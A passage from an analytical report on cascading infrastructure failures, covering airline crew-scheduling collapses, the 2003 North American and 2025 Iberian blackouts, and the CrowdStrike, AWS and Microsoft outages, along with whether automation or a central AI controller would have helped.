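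The two men also disagreed about the main cause. Watterson blamed a lack of preparation for winter, such as too little de-icing equipment, and said that a software fix would go live the day after the hearing. Murray blamed years of neglect of crew scheduling, and pointed out that other airlines had used SkySolver in the same storm without trouble. Each had a reason to favor his own version, since Murray's union was at odds with Southwest's managers. But they agreed on how the failure spread. Bad weather set it off, and better de-icing might have kept cancellations manageable. The disruption went on for days after the worst of the weather because Southwest no longer knew where its crews were. Other airlines recovered quickly, FlightGlobal reported, while the disruption cost Southwest about $800 million.

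The government's $140 million penalty against Southwest was 30 times larger than any it had previously imposed for breaking consumer protection law. It does little to settle the argument, because it concerned how Southwest treated passengers, including jammed customer phone lines, late notifications and slow refunds. The department made no finding about the crew software, and Southwest denied breaking the law. Only $35 million was due in cash, and most of the rest was credit for compensating passengers.

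### The weekend after the ground stop

The nationwide stop of 13 November 2026, which began with a flood of messages in the air traffic control network, lasted less than five hours. Lin (2026), in *'Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore'*, uses FlightAware's figures to count about 17,850 cancellations over three days: 9,201 on Friday, 6,698 on Saturday and at least 1,956 by Sunday evening. Almost half came on Saturday and Sunday, when controllers could again handle normal traffic.

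The Friday schedule had put each aircraft and crew where Saturday's first flights needed them. After the stop and hundreds of diversions, many were in other cities. Duty limits kept crews from flying late into the night to catch up, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026). In The Korea Times' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026), the aviation consultant Andrew Charlton said that an aircraft flies on to a third and a fourth city rather than shuttling between two. A missed flight on Friday can therefore affect passengers who were never near the original problem.

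On Saturday, Delta, United and American each cancelled about 20% of their flights and JetBlue cancelled 40%, according to the Khaleej Times' *Over 7,000 US flights canceled, delayed on Saturday* (2026). American prioritized international flights and flights to smaller cities outside its hubs to get aircraft and crews back into position.

Some of the weekend's cancellations would have happened anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026) gives 3.4% as the average cancellation rate before the stop. The rate was about 16% on Saturday. On Sunday it fell to 5.2% by the analytics firm Cirium's count, though FlightAware's count was higher. ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. flights approach normal after a weekend of ground stop disruptions* reports that late on Sunday American said its crews and aircraft were in place for a largely normal Monday.

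The airlines needed about two days to recover from a stop of less than five hours in November 2026, while Southwest took more than a week to return to a full schedule in 2022. The timing of the disruptions probably mattered as well as the weather. The 2026 disruption came all at once and then ended, so airlines could plan from one set of aircraft and crew positions. At Southwest, new cancellations kept arriving before the schedulers had recorded the previous ones.

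### More automation or more slack

One response is to automate more of the recovery. Controllers at an airline usually repair the aircraft schedule first, then the crews', then the passengers' bookings. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that this misses solutions a program could find only by considering all three together. Southwest's two programs are a good example of this problem. The problem is also the best argument so far for a single AI controller, which could plan for all three at once. But the controller would still need accurate positions, and schedulers working by phone couldn't supply those fast enough in 2022.

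Much of the case for automation comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Rodrigues and colleagues report lower recovery costs than with manual or step-by-step methods, but they work for a company that is building such a system. Javier Vidal told Lin that ground crews using radios and paper can lose track of which aircraft still need fuel or cleaning. He may well be right, but he runs Moonware, which sells software for that work.

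Southwest's later record offers some evidence from outside the software industry. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the airline's cash penalty because it had spent $112.4 million on its operations centre, partly on software for aircraft and crew recovery. In the first nine months of 2025, Southwest ranked third among the ten largest US carriers for both punctuality and the share of flights completed, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. However, it had spent more than $1 billion on improvements overall, so it is hard to credit the software alone. The 2022 figures also include part of the meltdown, and the 2025 figures mostly reflect ordinary days, so the comparison doesn't show how the new tools would cope with another mass cancellation.

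The other view is that airlines schedule their aircraft and crews too tightly to recover. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell said the airlines with more staff than they needed had coped best. Paul Hudson of the passenger group Flyers' Rights complained that the government sets no minimum for reserve crews or aircraft. Neither gave supporting data in the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, but the three-crew example shows why slack matters. Suppose the airline had made fuller use of its crews by starting them all at 5 a.m. The original schedule would still be legal, with the Denver flight landing right at the 5 p.m. limit. But after the delay, no crew could leave for Atlanta at 4 p.m. and land in time. Even the best possible program would have to cancel a flight unless the airline had a reserve crew in New York.

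Southwest only partly fits this argument. Watterson said it had more employees per aircraft than ever before, and Murray insisted there were enough pilots. More reserve pilots would have helped little while nobody could match them to aircraft. Southwest had too little slack elsewhere, such as in de-icing equipment and staff who could process schedule changes.

Automation and slack therefore solve different problems. Better software makes better use of an airline's slack, as the Denver swap did, but an airline can also use it to run a tighter schedule, which leaves less room to recover from disruption. Optimisation can also help plan the reserves themselves, as *Reliable Reserve-Crew Scheduling for Airlines* (2022) discusses, but the airline still has to pay for crews it won't need on most days.

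## Power grids: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

A power grid also needs reserves it won't use most days, but it has seconds rather than hours to bring them in. In North America in 2003, operators had about an hour to prevent a blackout and didn't know anything was wrong. In Spain and Portugal in 2025, the operators' screens worked, but the final collapse took less than 90 seconds.

### What happens when a power station drops out

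Suppose a power station producing 1 GW, about as much as a large nuclear reactor, breaks down on an isolated grid that runs at 50 Hz. Relays disconnect it within a fraction of a second. The grid is now short of 1 GW, and the missing energy comes from the spinning rotors of the other generators, which slow down. The frequency falls at a rate of

50 Hz × missing power / (2 × energy stored in the rotors).

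If the remaining generators have a capacity of 25 GW and their rotors store enough energy to supply that much power for 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second. In continental Europe, automatic equipment starts to cut off groups of customers at 49 Hz, which this grid would reach in about 4 seconds.

Within those seconds, a governor on each turbine measures the speed of the shaft and opens the steam or water valve further as the speed drops. With a common setting, each generator raises its output by 4% of its capacity for every 0.1 Hz that the frequency falls. Since 4% of 25 GW is 1 GW, the frequency settles at about 49.9 Hz if every generator has room to increase its output. The governors don't need instructions from a control centre, because the frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid.

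The control centre's computers then raise the output targets of selected power stations, which brings the frequency back to 50 Hz over a few minutes. This frees the governors' reserve for the next failure. Electricity markets largely determine, hours or a day ahead, which stations will be running.

Operators therefore have little influence over the first few seconds of a failure, and the outcome depends largely on whether the automatic settings are compatible. *Review of 1998 Disturbances*, a US study, lists poorly coordinated protection among the factors behind that year's disturbances.

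### Planning for one failure at a time

Grid operators follow a rule called N−1, which requires the grid to keep working after it loses any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose a city draws 500 MW through three identical lines that can each carry 250 MW. If one line trips, the other two can still supply the city, running at full capacity. But losing a second line would put all 500 MW on the third, so operators have to reduce the flow or find another route before that happens. The North American rules in 2003 gave them 30 minutes to do so.

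The rule covers only one loss at a time, partly because combinations of losses are so numerous. A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single failures but about 50 million possible pairs.

To check even the single failures, the control centre's computers need an accurate picture of the grid, but the meter readings never quite agree. Suppose one line feeds a substation and two lines leave it. The meters show 100 MW entering and 60 MW and 46 MW leaving, which is impossible. A program called a state estimator looks for the values that best fit the readings while obeying the laws of physics. If all three meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 102 MW entering and 58 MW and 44 MW leaving. The estimator does this for the whole grid at once, and another program then removes each element in turn from the resulting model to calculate what would overload.

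The estimator also needs an accurate record of which lines are in service. If a line has tripped but the model still includes it, the readings may not fit any state the model allows, and the estimator then produces no usable result.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout started on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility that served Cleveland and Akron. The official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). FirstEnergy's operators monitored its lines from Akron. MISO, the Midwest's grid organisation, was supposed to monitor a wider area with its state estimator. Both lost track of the grid that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

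MISO's estimator stopped giving usable results shortly after noon because its model still included a line in Indiana that was out of service. An analyst switched off the program's automatic runs, which normally took place every five minutes, corrected the model, and then went to lunch without switching the runs back on. Colleagues noticed at about 2:40 p.m., but by then the model was wrong about another line, and the estimator failed again. It was working properly by about 4:04 p.m., two minutes before the cascade accelerated.

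FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled at 2:14 p.m. The SCADA system still collected much valid data, according to BTW Media, so the operators still had readings. But they relied on alarms to pick out the few that needed attention, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well.

The alarm program had a race condition, a mistake that makes the result depend on the timing of two processes. Suppose two processes are each adding an alarm to a shared list. Both look up the next free line and find line 12. One writes its alarm there, and a moment later the other writes over it. A correct program locks the list while one process is using it. In XA/21, the General Electric software that FirstEnergy used, a coding error let two processes write to the same data at once. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

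GE took about eight weeks to find the error. The failure occurred only when the timing was right to within milliseconds, so engineers had to slow the program down to reproduce it, GE's Mike Unum told The Register. He said the software had run for more than three million hours without showing the fault. By the same reasoning as for reactor software, that record justifies 95% confidence only that the program fails less than once in a million hours. If 100 control rooms ran it day and night, it could still fail in one of them about once a year.

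FirstEnergy's main server failed at 2:41 p.m., probably because of the stalled program and the data queuing up behind it. A backup server took over all the programs as they were, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the servers and thought they had solved the problem. They didn't ask the operators whether the alarms worked, and the alarms still didn't work. The British flight-plan backup of 2023 failed differently, by repeating the main system's error on the same input.

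At 3:05 p.m. a major line near Cleveland sagged into a tree and tripped, even though it was carrying less than half of its rated load. Its power shifted to other lines, two of which also touched trees and tripped, at 3:32 and 3:41. Neighbouring utilities telephoned to report problems, but FirstEnergy's operators were receiving no alarms and were slow to believe the reports. They realised at about 3:42 that the alarm system had failed, almost an hour and a half after it stopped. Until then they "remained unaware that their electrical system condition was beginning to degrade", according to the investigators' interim findings, quoted in CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*.

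Just before 4:06 p.m. a relay disconnected the last major line from eastern Ohio into the north of the state. The line's high current and low voltage matched the relay's setting for a distant short circuit, although there was no short circuit. Power surged onto other routes, and more relays opened. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

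Operators could probably have prevented the rest of the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before that last line tripped. That is about 2.4% of the demand the grid eventually lost.

The software error was only one of several causes. According to BTW Media, investigators identified four groups of causes: FirstEnergy understood its own system poorly, lost track of the system's condition and let trees grow too close to its lines, and the regional organisations gave it too little help. Overgrown trees are an avoidable failure of the kind that Perrow excluded from his theory. But the alarm failure mattered a great deal, because the operators would still have had time to make up for the other mistakes if they had known what was happening to the lines.

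### Spain's voltage problem

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout with support from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

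Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, the flow of energy back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and equipment, which does no useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little power, so voltages tend to rise at those times.

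Conventional power stations in Spain were supposed to absorb reactive power when the voltage was high, but several absorbed less than the transmission grid operator, Red Eléctrica, required. Wind and solar plants had to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. If such plants absorb 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) for every 100 MW they produce, cutting their output by 500 MW reduces absorption by 100 Mvar, and the voltage rises.

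Spain also had shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators switched them on and off by hand.

Spain's voltage rules left little margin for error. Most of Europe limits the voltage on its 400 kV lines to 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its operating limits while some of its generators were about to disconnect.

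### Twenty-two seconds

Voltages in Spain began to vary noticeably at 10:30 a.m. At 12:03 p.m., the grid began to oscillate about every 1.6 seconds, mostly in Spain and Portugal. The panel traced this oscillation to power converters in southern Spain, which are electronics that connect some plants to the grid. Another oscillation started at 12:19, with generators in distant parts of Europe swinging against each other about every five seconds.

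Spanish and French operators reduced exports to France and switched on more lines, as their common procedure required. This damped the oscillations, but each line then carried less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. The table shows what happened next.

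| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, which disconnects 355 MW of wind and solar generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
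| 12:33:19 | Generators in Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses. |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. The Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe only 22 seconds after the trip near Granada.

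Automatic settings played a large part in this. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kV when the Granada transformer tripped, which was within even the stricter European limit. In Badajoz, the control centre's last readings were between about 430 and 434 kV, below Spain's higher limit, although the true voltage may have risen further afterwards. The panel found that some plants had set their overvoltage protection below the required level. Some also disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Rooftop solar systems switched themselves off too, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local distribution companies could see most of them.

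The grid's emergency plans worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of power. When the frequency fell, automatic equipment cut off customers. This helps to balance supply and demand, but it also reduces the power flowing on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia (energy stored in heavy spinning rotors) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid either.

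The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds. This did not count as a voltage violation on the European scale for classifying grid incidents, which includes only those lasting over 30 seconds. This comes from a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

Automatic protection also kept the blackout from spreading. It disconnected the lines to France, which left the rest of Europe almost unaffected, as heise reports in *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

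### Whether a central controller had time

A central controller would have had the best chance of preventing the 2025 blackout between 10:30 and 12:32. Operators had two hours of warning in that period, and they acted on the oscillations. But they couldn't see in real time how far the generators were falling short on reactive power, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). EPRI, a US electricity research institute, regards voltage swings as large and fast as that morning's as a sign of ineffective voltage control. If a program had predicted how each measure against the oscillations would affect the voltage, operators might have kept more shunt reactors connected or started another power station.

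The Granada trip came 57 seconds after 12:32:00. Operators could not have noticed the voltage rise, chosen which reactors to connect and switched them on by hand in that time, but a computer could have. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and the panel recommends automatic control of the shunt reactors.

But that automation doesn't have to be central. A device beside each reactor can measure the local voltage and connect the reactor when it is too high, much as a governor responds to the speed of its own turbine. The panel also wants wind and solar plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and their own controllers can do this on site. Local devices can work against each other if their settings are badly chosen, so someone still has to coordinate them, but that can be done months in advance.

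By the time the plants near Badajoz disconnected, only three seconds remained. A central controller would probably have acted too late, because it would first have had to collect fresh measurements, recognise a kind of failure that no emergency plan covered, and send commands to the right equipment. It also couldn't have commanded the rooftop systems that nobody monitored.

The 2025 blackout is therefore good evidence for faster automatic voltage control, but weaker evidence for putting one controller in charge. A single AI controller might have helped during the two hours of warning, but only if it had the measurements that the human operators lacked, and with those measurements the operators might have prevented the blackout themselves.

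### Who was to blame

The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and the parties disagree about who was at fault. Red Eléctrica says the power stations failed to do their job. In its report, Red Eléctrica (2025) said it had made the usual daily calculations, "always assuming that all groups comply" with their obligations. It denied wrongdoing again after the panel's final report, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

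The large utilities replied that their plants had followed the rules and that Red Eléctrica was responsible for having enough voltage control available. They could point to a power station in Andalusia that became unavailable the evening before the blackout. According to Gouverneur, another plant took its place overnight, but Red Eléctrica decided in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

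Spain's government criticised both sides. Sara Aagesen, the minister responsible for energy, emphasised that some plants had disconnected too early, according to Strategic Energy. The government also had to defend its own policy, because the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the government and some experts denied that either policy had exposed the grid to a blackout.

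In a statement published by Strategic Energy, associations of renewable generators said the law had not allowed their plants to take part in voltage control. Spain changed that rule on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

Most of these criticisms are compatible. The panel's briefing supports Red Eléctrica's complaint, because some conventional generators followed their reactive power targets less than the required 75% of the time. But the rules didn't specify how quickly generators had to respond to a change in voltage, and they set no financial penalty for missing a target. Red Eléctrica's defence is also weakened by its lack of a live view of the shortfall, since an operator that assumes everyone will comply needs to know when they don't. Regulators had accepted both the 435 kV limit and the fixed proportion for renewables.

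The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says that neither too much renewable energy nor too little inertia caused the collapse. That seems right about the technology, since modern wind and solar plants can control voltage if the rules require it. Under the rules of April 2025, though, whenever solar power displaced a conventional station, the grid had less equipment that responded to voltage. The share of renewables therefore mattered, but changing the rules was enough to fix that part of the problem.

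Nobody is likely to work out exactly how much each party was to blame. Several plant owners told the panel that they had no fault records from the day, and the panel could not determine why some plants disconnected.

### Starting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a total blackout, engineers begin with the few stations that can start on their own, such as a hydroelectric plant that uses batteries to open its water gates. This is called a black start. The first station sends power along a line to a second, which can then start. Engineers connect customers in small blocks and build an island, a small grid that runs separately. They later match the islands' voltages, frequencies and the timing of their alternating currents, then join them.

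Reconnecting customers changes the frequency of a small island much more than that of a large grid. With the governor setting described earlier, adding 10 MW of demand lowers the frequency by about 0.001 Hz on a 25 GW grid, but by 0.25 Hz on an island with 100 MW of generators. Staff also can't be sure how much power a block of customers will draw, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start at once. Rooftop solar panels may come back at the same moment and offset some of that demand.

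Spain could draw power from France and Morocco and extend it inwards from the borders, so it did not have to rely on black starts alone. Gas and hydroelectric plants were also important, according to an early analysis by FAU (2025), a German university. Several black starts failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours.

Portugal's grid connects only to Spain's, so it initially had to restart on its own. ENTSO-E (2025) reported that the two Portuguese power stations equipped for a black start both failed at first. One succeeded at 4:11 p.m. and the other at 5:26 p.m., nearly five hours after the blackout. Recovery sped up at 6:36 p.m., when operators reconnected a line from Spain. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m. By 7 a.m., 99.95% of Spanish demand was back, according to Red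 Eléctrica (2025).

Communication problems slowed the restoration of power. Red Eléctrica and its Portuguese counterpart could still make calls, but the voice systems of some distribution companies and power stations failed, POWER Magazine reports. Staff at many companies have to agree on the next step, so a broken phone link can delay a power station that is ready to start. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communication that doesn't use public networks.

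Manual equipment helped Ukraine recover quickly from a cyberattack in 2015. On 23 December, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies, which could no longer trust their control computers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours, although the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for some time afterwards. This was much easier than a black start because the rest of Ukraine's grid still had power. It also required breakers that people could operate on site and enough staff who knew how to operate them. A company that relies fully on remote control may eventually lack both the breakers and the staff.

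### Findings published in 2026

In April 2026, an ENTSO-E panel reported that overvoltage had also caused a blackout in North Macedonia, according to Balkan Green Energy News. This makes the Iberian failure look less like a purely Spanish problem. In Wyoming, a 2026 report on an outage that cut off 250,000 homes and businesses in November 2025 pointed mainly to poor communication between people during maintenance work, rather than to software (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role*).

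Customers that disconnect automatically are a newer problem. In 2026, data centres suddenly stopped drawing 3 GW from the grid run by PJM, which covers all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) compares this with a 2024 event that NERC examined in *Incident Review Large Load Loss*.

The 2024 event started with a fault on a single 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, and each attempt caused a brief dip in voltage. Many of the data centres had equipment that counted these dips and, after three within a minute, switched the centre to backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Demand fell by about 1,500 MW almost at once, which surprised the grid's operators.

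Losing that much demand raises the frequency and the voltage. Neither reached a dangerous level in 2024, but the 2026 loss was twice as large. The N−1 rule also offers less protection here than it seems to, because planners have mostly prepared for the sudden loss of large generators. If many data centres use the same setting, one fault can disconnect all of them, even though they have different owners and locations. Savalia expects rules soon that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

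## Shared suppliers: the CrowdStrike, Amazon and Microsoft outages

An airline, a hospital and a court that share a supplier can all fail on the same morning, as can data centres that share a setting. Three of the largest cases involved a security program in 2024, a cloud provider in 2025 and an email service in 2026.

### CrowdStrike and the 21st value

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads as the machine starts. Windows stops the whole machine when a program in the kernel has a serious error, rather than closing just that program as it would an ordinary one.

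CrowdStrike updates both Falcon and its content files, which tell Falcon what suspicious behaviour to look for. In February 2024, a new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the tool that checked content files before release was also designed for 21 fields, but the part of Falcon that applied the rules received only 20 values to compare with those fields.

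This did no harm for months because no earlier content file had used the 21st field, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file with a rule that used it. Falcon looked for a 21st value and read past the end of its list into other memory, which crashed Windows. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

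CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total, but many of them were at airlines, banks and hospitals. A supplier's overall market share can therefore be a poor guide to how much damage its failure will do.

A machine that can't finish starting often can't download a fix, so staff had to go to many of the machines, start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some companies had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

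### What staged release protects against

In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group of machines and checks that they still work before sending it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed, or about 85,000, it would have lost contact with them within minutes and could have stopped the release.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But the content files went to everyone at once, including customers who had chosen an older version to be safe. CrowdStrike did this because a computer that waits a day for a new rule is exposed to the new attack for that day. Waiting an hour would have reduced protection much less and would have been long enough to notice this fault. The company has since started releasing content files in stages too.

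Staging also gives otherwise identical machines some temporary diversity, because some run the new file while others still run the old one.

### Why Delta took five days

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main rivals were mostly back to normal within two or three. Delta relied heavily on Windows, and after its crew-tracking software restarted, it couldn't process the backlog of changes fast enough, a problem similar to Southwest's in 2022. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and that the outage cost the airline $500 million.

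Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. CrowdStrike and Microsoft said that Delta had turned down their offers of help, and Microsoft suggested that the airline had not modernised its computers as its competitors had. Delta rejected this and pointed to the billions it had spent on technology. Although the suppliers had an interest in blaming Delta, the comparison with other airlines partly supports them. CrowdStrike's file stopped Delta's computers, but it can't by itself explain why Delta took longer to recover than other airlines that had received the same file.

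### Amazon's empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases to other companies. Its Northern Virginia region failed on 20 October 2025 because a single address went missing. That region is the most popular one, according to InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* (2025).

A program that wants to use an online service first looks up the service's name in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns a numerical address. AWS's database service, DynamoDB, runs on a very large number of machines, so software constantly updates the addresses to avoid machines that are broken or busy. One program, the Planner, draws up lists of addresses called plans. Another, the Enactor, enters them in the directory. AWS ran three Enactors independently, so that updates would continue if one of them failed. That night two of them got in each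 other's way:

1. Enactor A picked up a plan, confirmed that it was newer than the one in use, and was then unusually slow to enter it.
2. Enactor B entered a much newer plan and began to delete outdated ones.
3. Enactor A finally entered its plan, which by now was old, over the newer one.
4. Enactor B's clean-up reached the old plan and deleted it, although it was now the one in use.

DynamoDB's record was now empty, so programs looking for the database found no address. The automation couldn't repair the record, and engineers had to do it by hand. The fault was a race condition, the same type of mistake as in the alarm program in Ohio in 2003. It could only happen with at least two Enactors, so the redundancy meant to keep the service running contributed to the outage. Perrow had complained of this side effect of redundancy.

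AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the database errors from 11:48 p.m. to 2:40 a.m. Pacific time, a little under three hours. The whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's system for renting out servers tracked available physical machines in DynamoDB, and those records had expired. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all at once and fell so far behind that engineers had to limit new requests. Some new servers then started before their network settings arrived. Automatic health checks wrongly marked servers as faulty and took them out of use, which caused connection errors until 2:09 p.m. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic removal.

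When AWS failed, its customers' services failed too. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Many of Signal's users had probably never dealt with AWS. This kind of indirect dependence is a common problem with shared suppliers, because a company can list its own suppliers but often doesn't know who supplies those suppliers.

AWS turned off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. Returning to manual updates permanently would have been impractical because the system manages hundreds of thousands of records. A simpler precaution would have been to have each Enactor check the plan's age again at the moment of entering it.

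### Microsoft's gateways

On 12 November 2026, the day before the nationwide ground stop in the United States, Microsoft's email and calendar service, Exchange Online, failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), issued eight days later, attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the gateway servers, which receive connections from users' mail programs and pass them on.

The defect came from a correction Microsoft made in July. Under certain loads, too many processes on a gateway waited for the same lock on shared data. The waiting processes used up the server's memory and processing power until it stopped responding.

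Unlike CrowdStrike's file, this change was released in stages. It spread over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*. A staged release can only reveal faults that appear during the release. This fault needed heavy traffic and was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft's load tests had mostly used older machines with fewer. By the time the fault appeared, it was on gateways everywhere.

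Three ordinary conditions exposed it. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was out of service, so the remaining servers each carried about 16% more traffic. Microsoft first attributed the lost capacity to an unrelated problem and later to planned maintenance. Fifteen hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams had automatically moved its traffic to the same gateways. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak.

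As gateways stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic software sent their connections to the ones that still worked, which overloaded those too, in the same kind of cascade as on Ohio's power lines. Within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive, and barriers meant to keep a failure within one group of servers did not hold, as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports. (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* applies the 80% to North America only.)

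Microsoft also had a second set of gateways, built differently from the first. Teams and the file-sharing services recovered earlier because they switched to the second set. Exchange Online could not switch, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026).

Repair was slow partly because when engineers restarted a gateway, all the waiting connections arrived at once and it stopped again, much as refrigerators and heaters overload a grid that is just restarting. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing changes are also better suited to recent mistakes, and couldn't quickly reverse a change that was months old. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes an earlier failure of Microsoft's cloud in which engineers blocked further changes and went back to the last configuration known to work. This time they had to write a correction, take the servers out of service in groups, and restart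 each one twice.

The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes by Microsoft's count, though not every customer was cut off the whole time. The consultant Tony Redmond was without email for nearly 18 hours (Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour. One of its executives, Jason Henderson, has a separate goal of getting urgent security fixes safely to every server within an hour of detecting a problem. In another incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to spread, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Faster fixes are valuable, but Henderson's goal leaves little time to release them in stages. CrowdStrike's file did its damage in 78 minutes. A staged one-hour release could still have caught that file if the supplier had watched each stage,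 but it would not catch a defect that takes three months to appear.

### Courts, police and hospitals

The United Kingdom's Supreme Court stopped receiving emails, though its online portal still worked (ABC News' *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026)). Manchester Crown Court sent jurors home early because of computer delays, according to a Sky News report relayed by Vedomosti (2026). Several British police forces had problems with online forms and asked people to phone instead.

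Hospitals and doctors' surgeries had more at stake. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Some operations were cancelled, some staff went back to paper records, and urgent referrals, including those for cancer, were disrupted. The GMB union said staff on the emergency and medical advice lines couldn't pass on patient data in the usual way, but that calls about life-threatening cases were unlikely to have been affected (UA.News' *Microsoft outage affects NHS and UK police*). Lowden and Pye's *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (2026) notes that Northern Ireland's health service doesn't rely primarily on Microsoft.

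People used telephones and paper for much of what they normally do by email. The Indian airlines Air India and IndiGo lost email but kept flying (Barik, in *Microsoft global outage*). These fallbacks worked because they didn't depend on Exchange Online, a condition that is easy to overlook when planning. Matt Saunders of the consultancy Adaptavist told The Independent that staff could meet by phone, but that this is hard when everyone's number is in a system that is also down (Cuthbertson, in *Microsoft outage is ‘one of the most economically damaging in history’*).

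El Cronista writes that Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, while Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) relays a report that some emails never reached their recipients. Both could be true, because a bounced message goes back to its sender, who can send it again.

### What the outages cost

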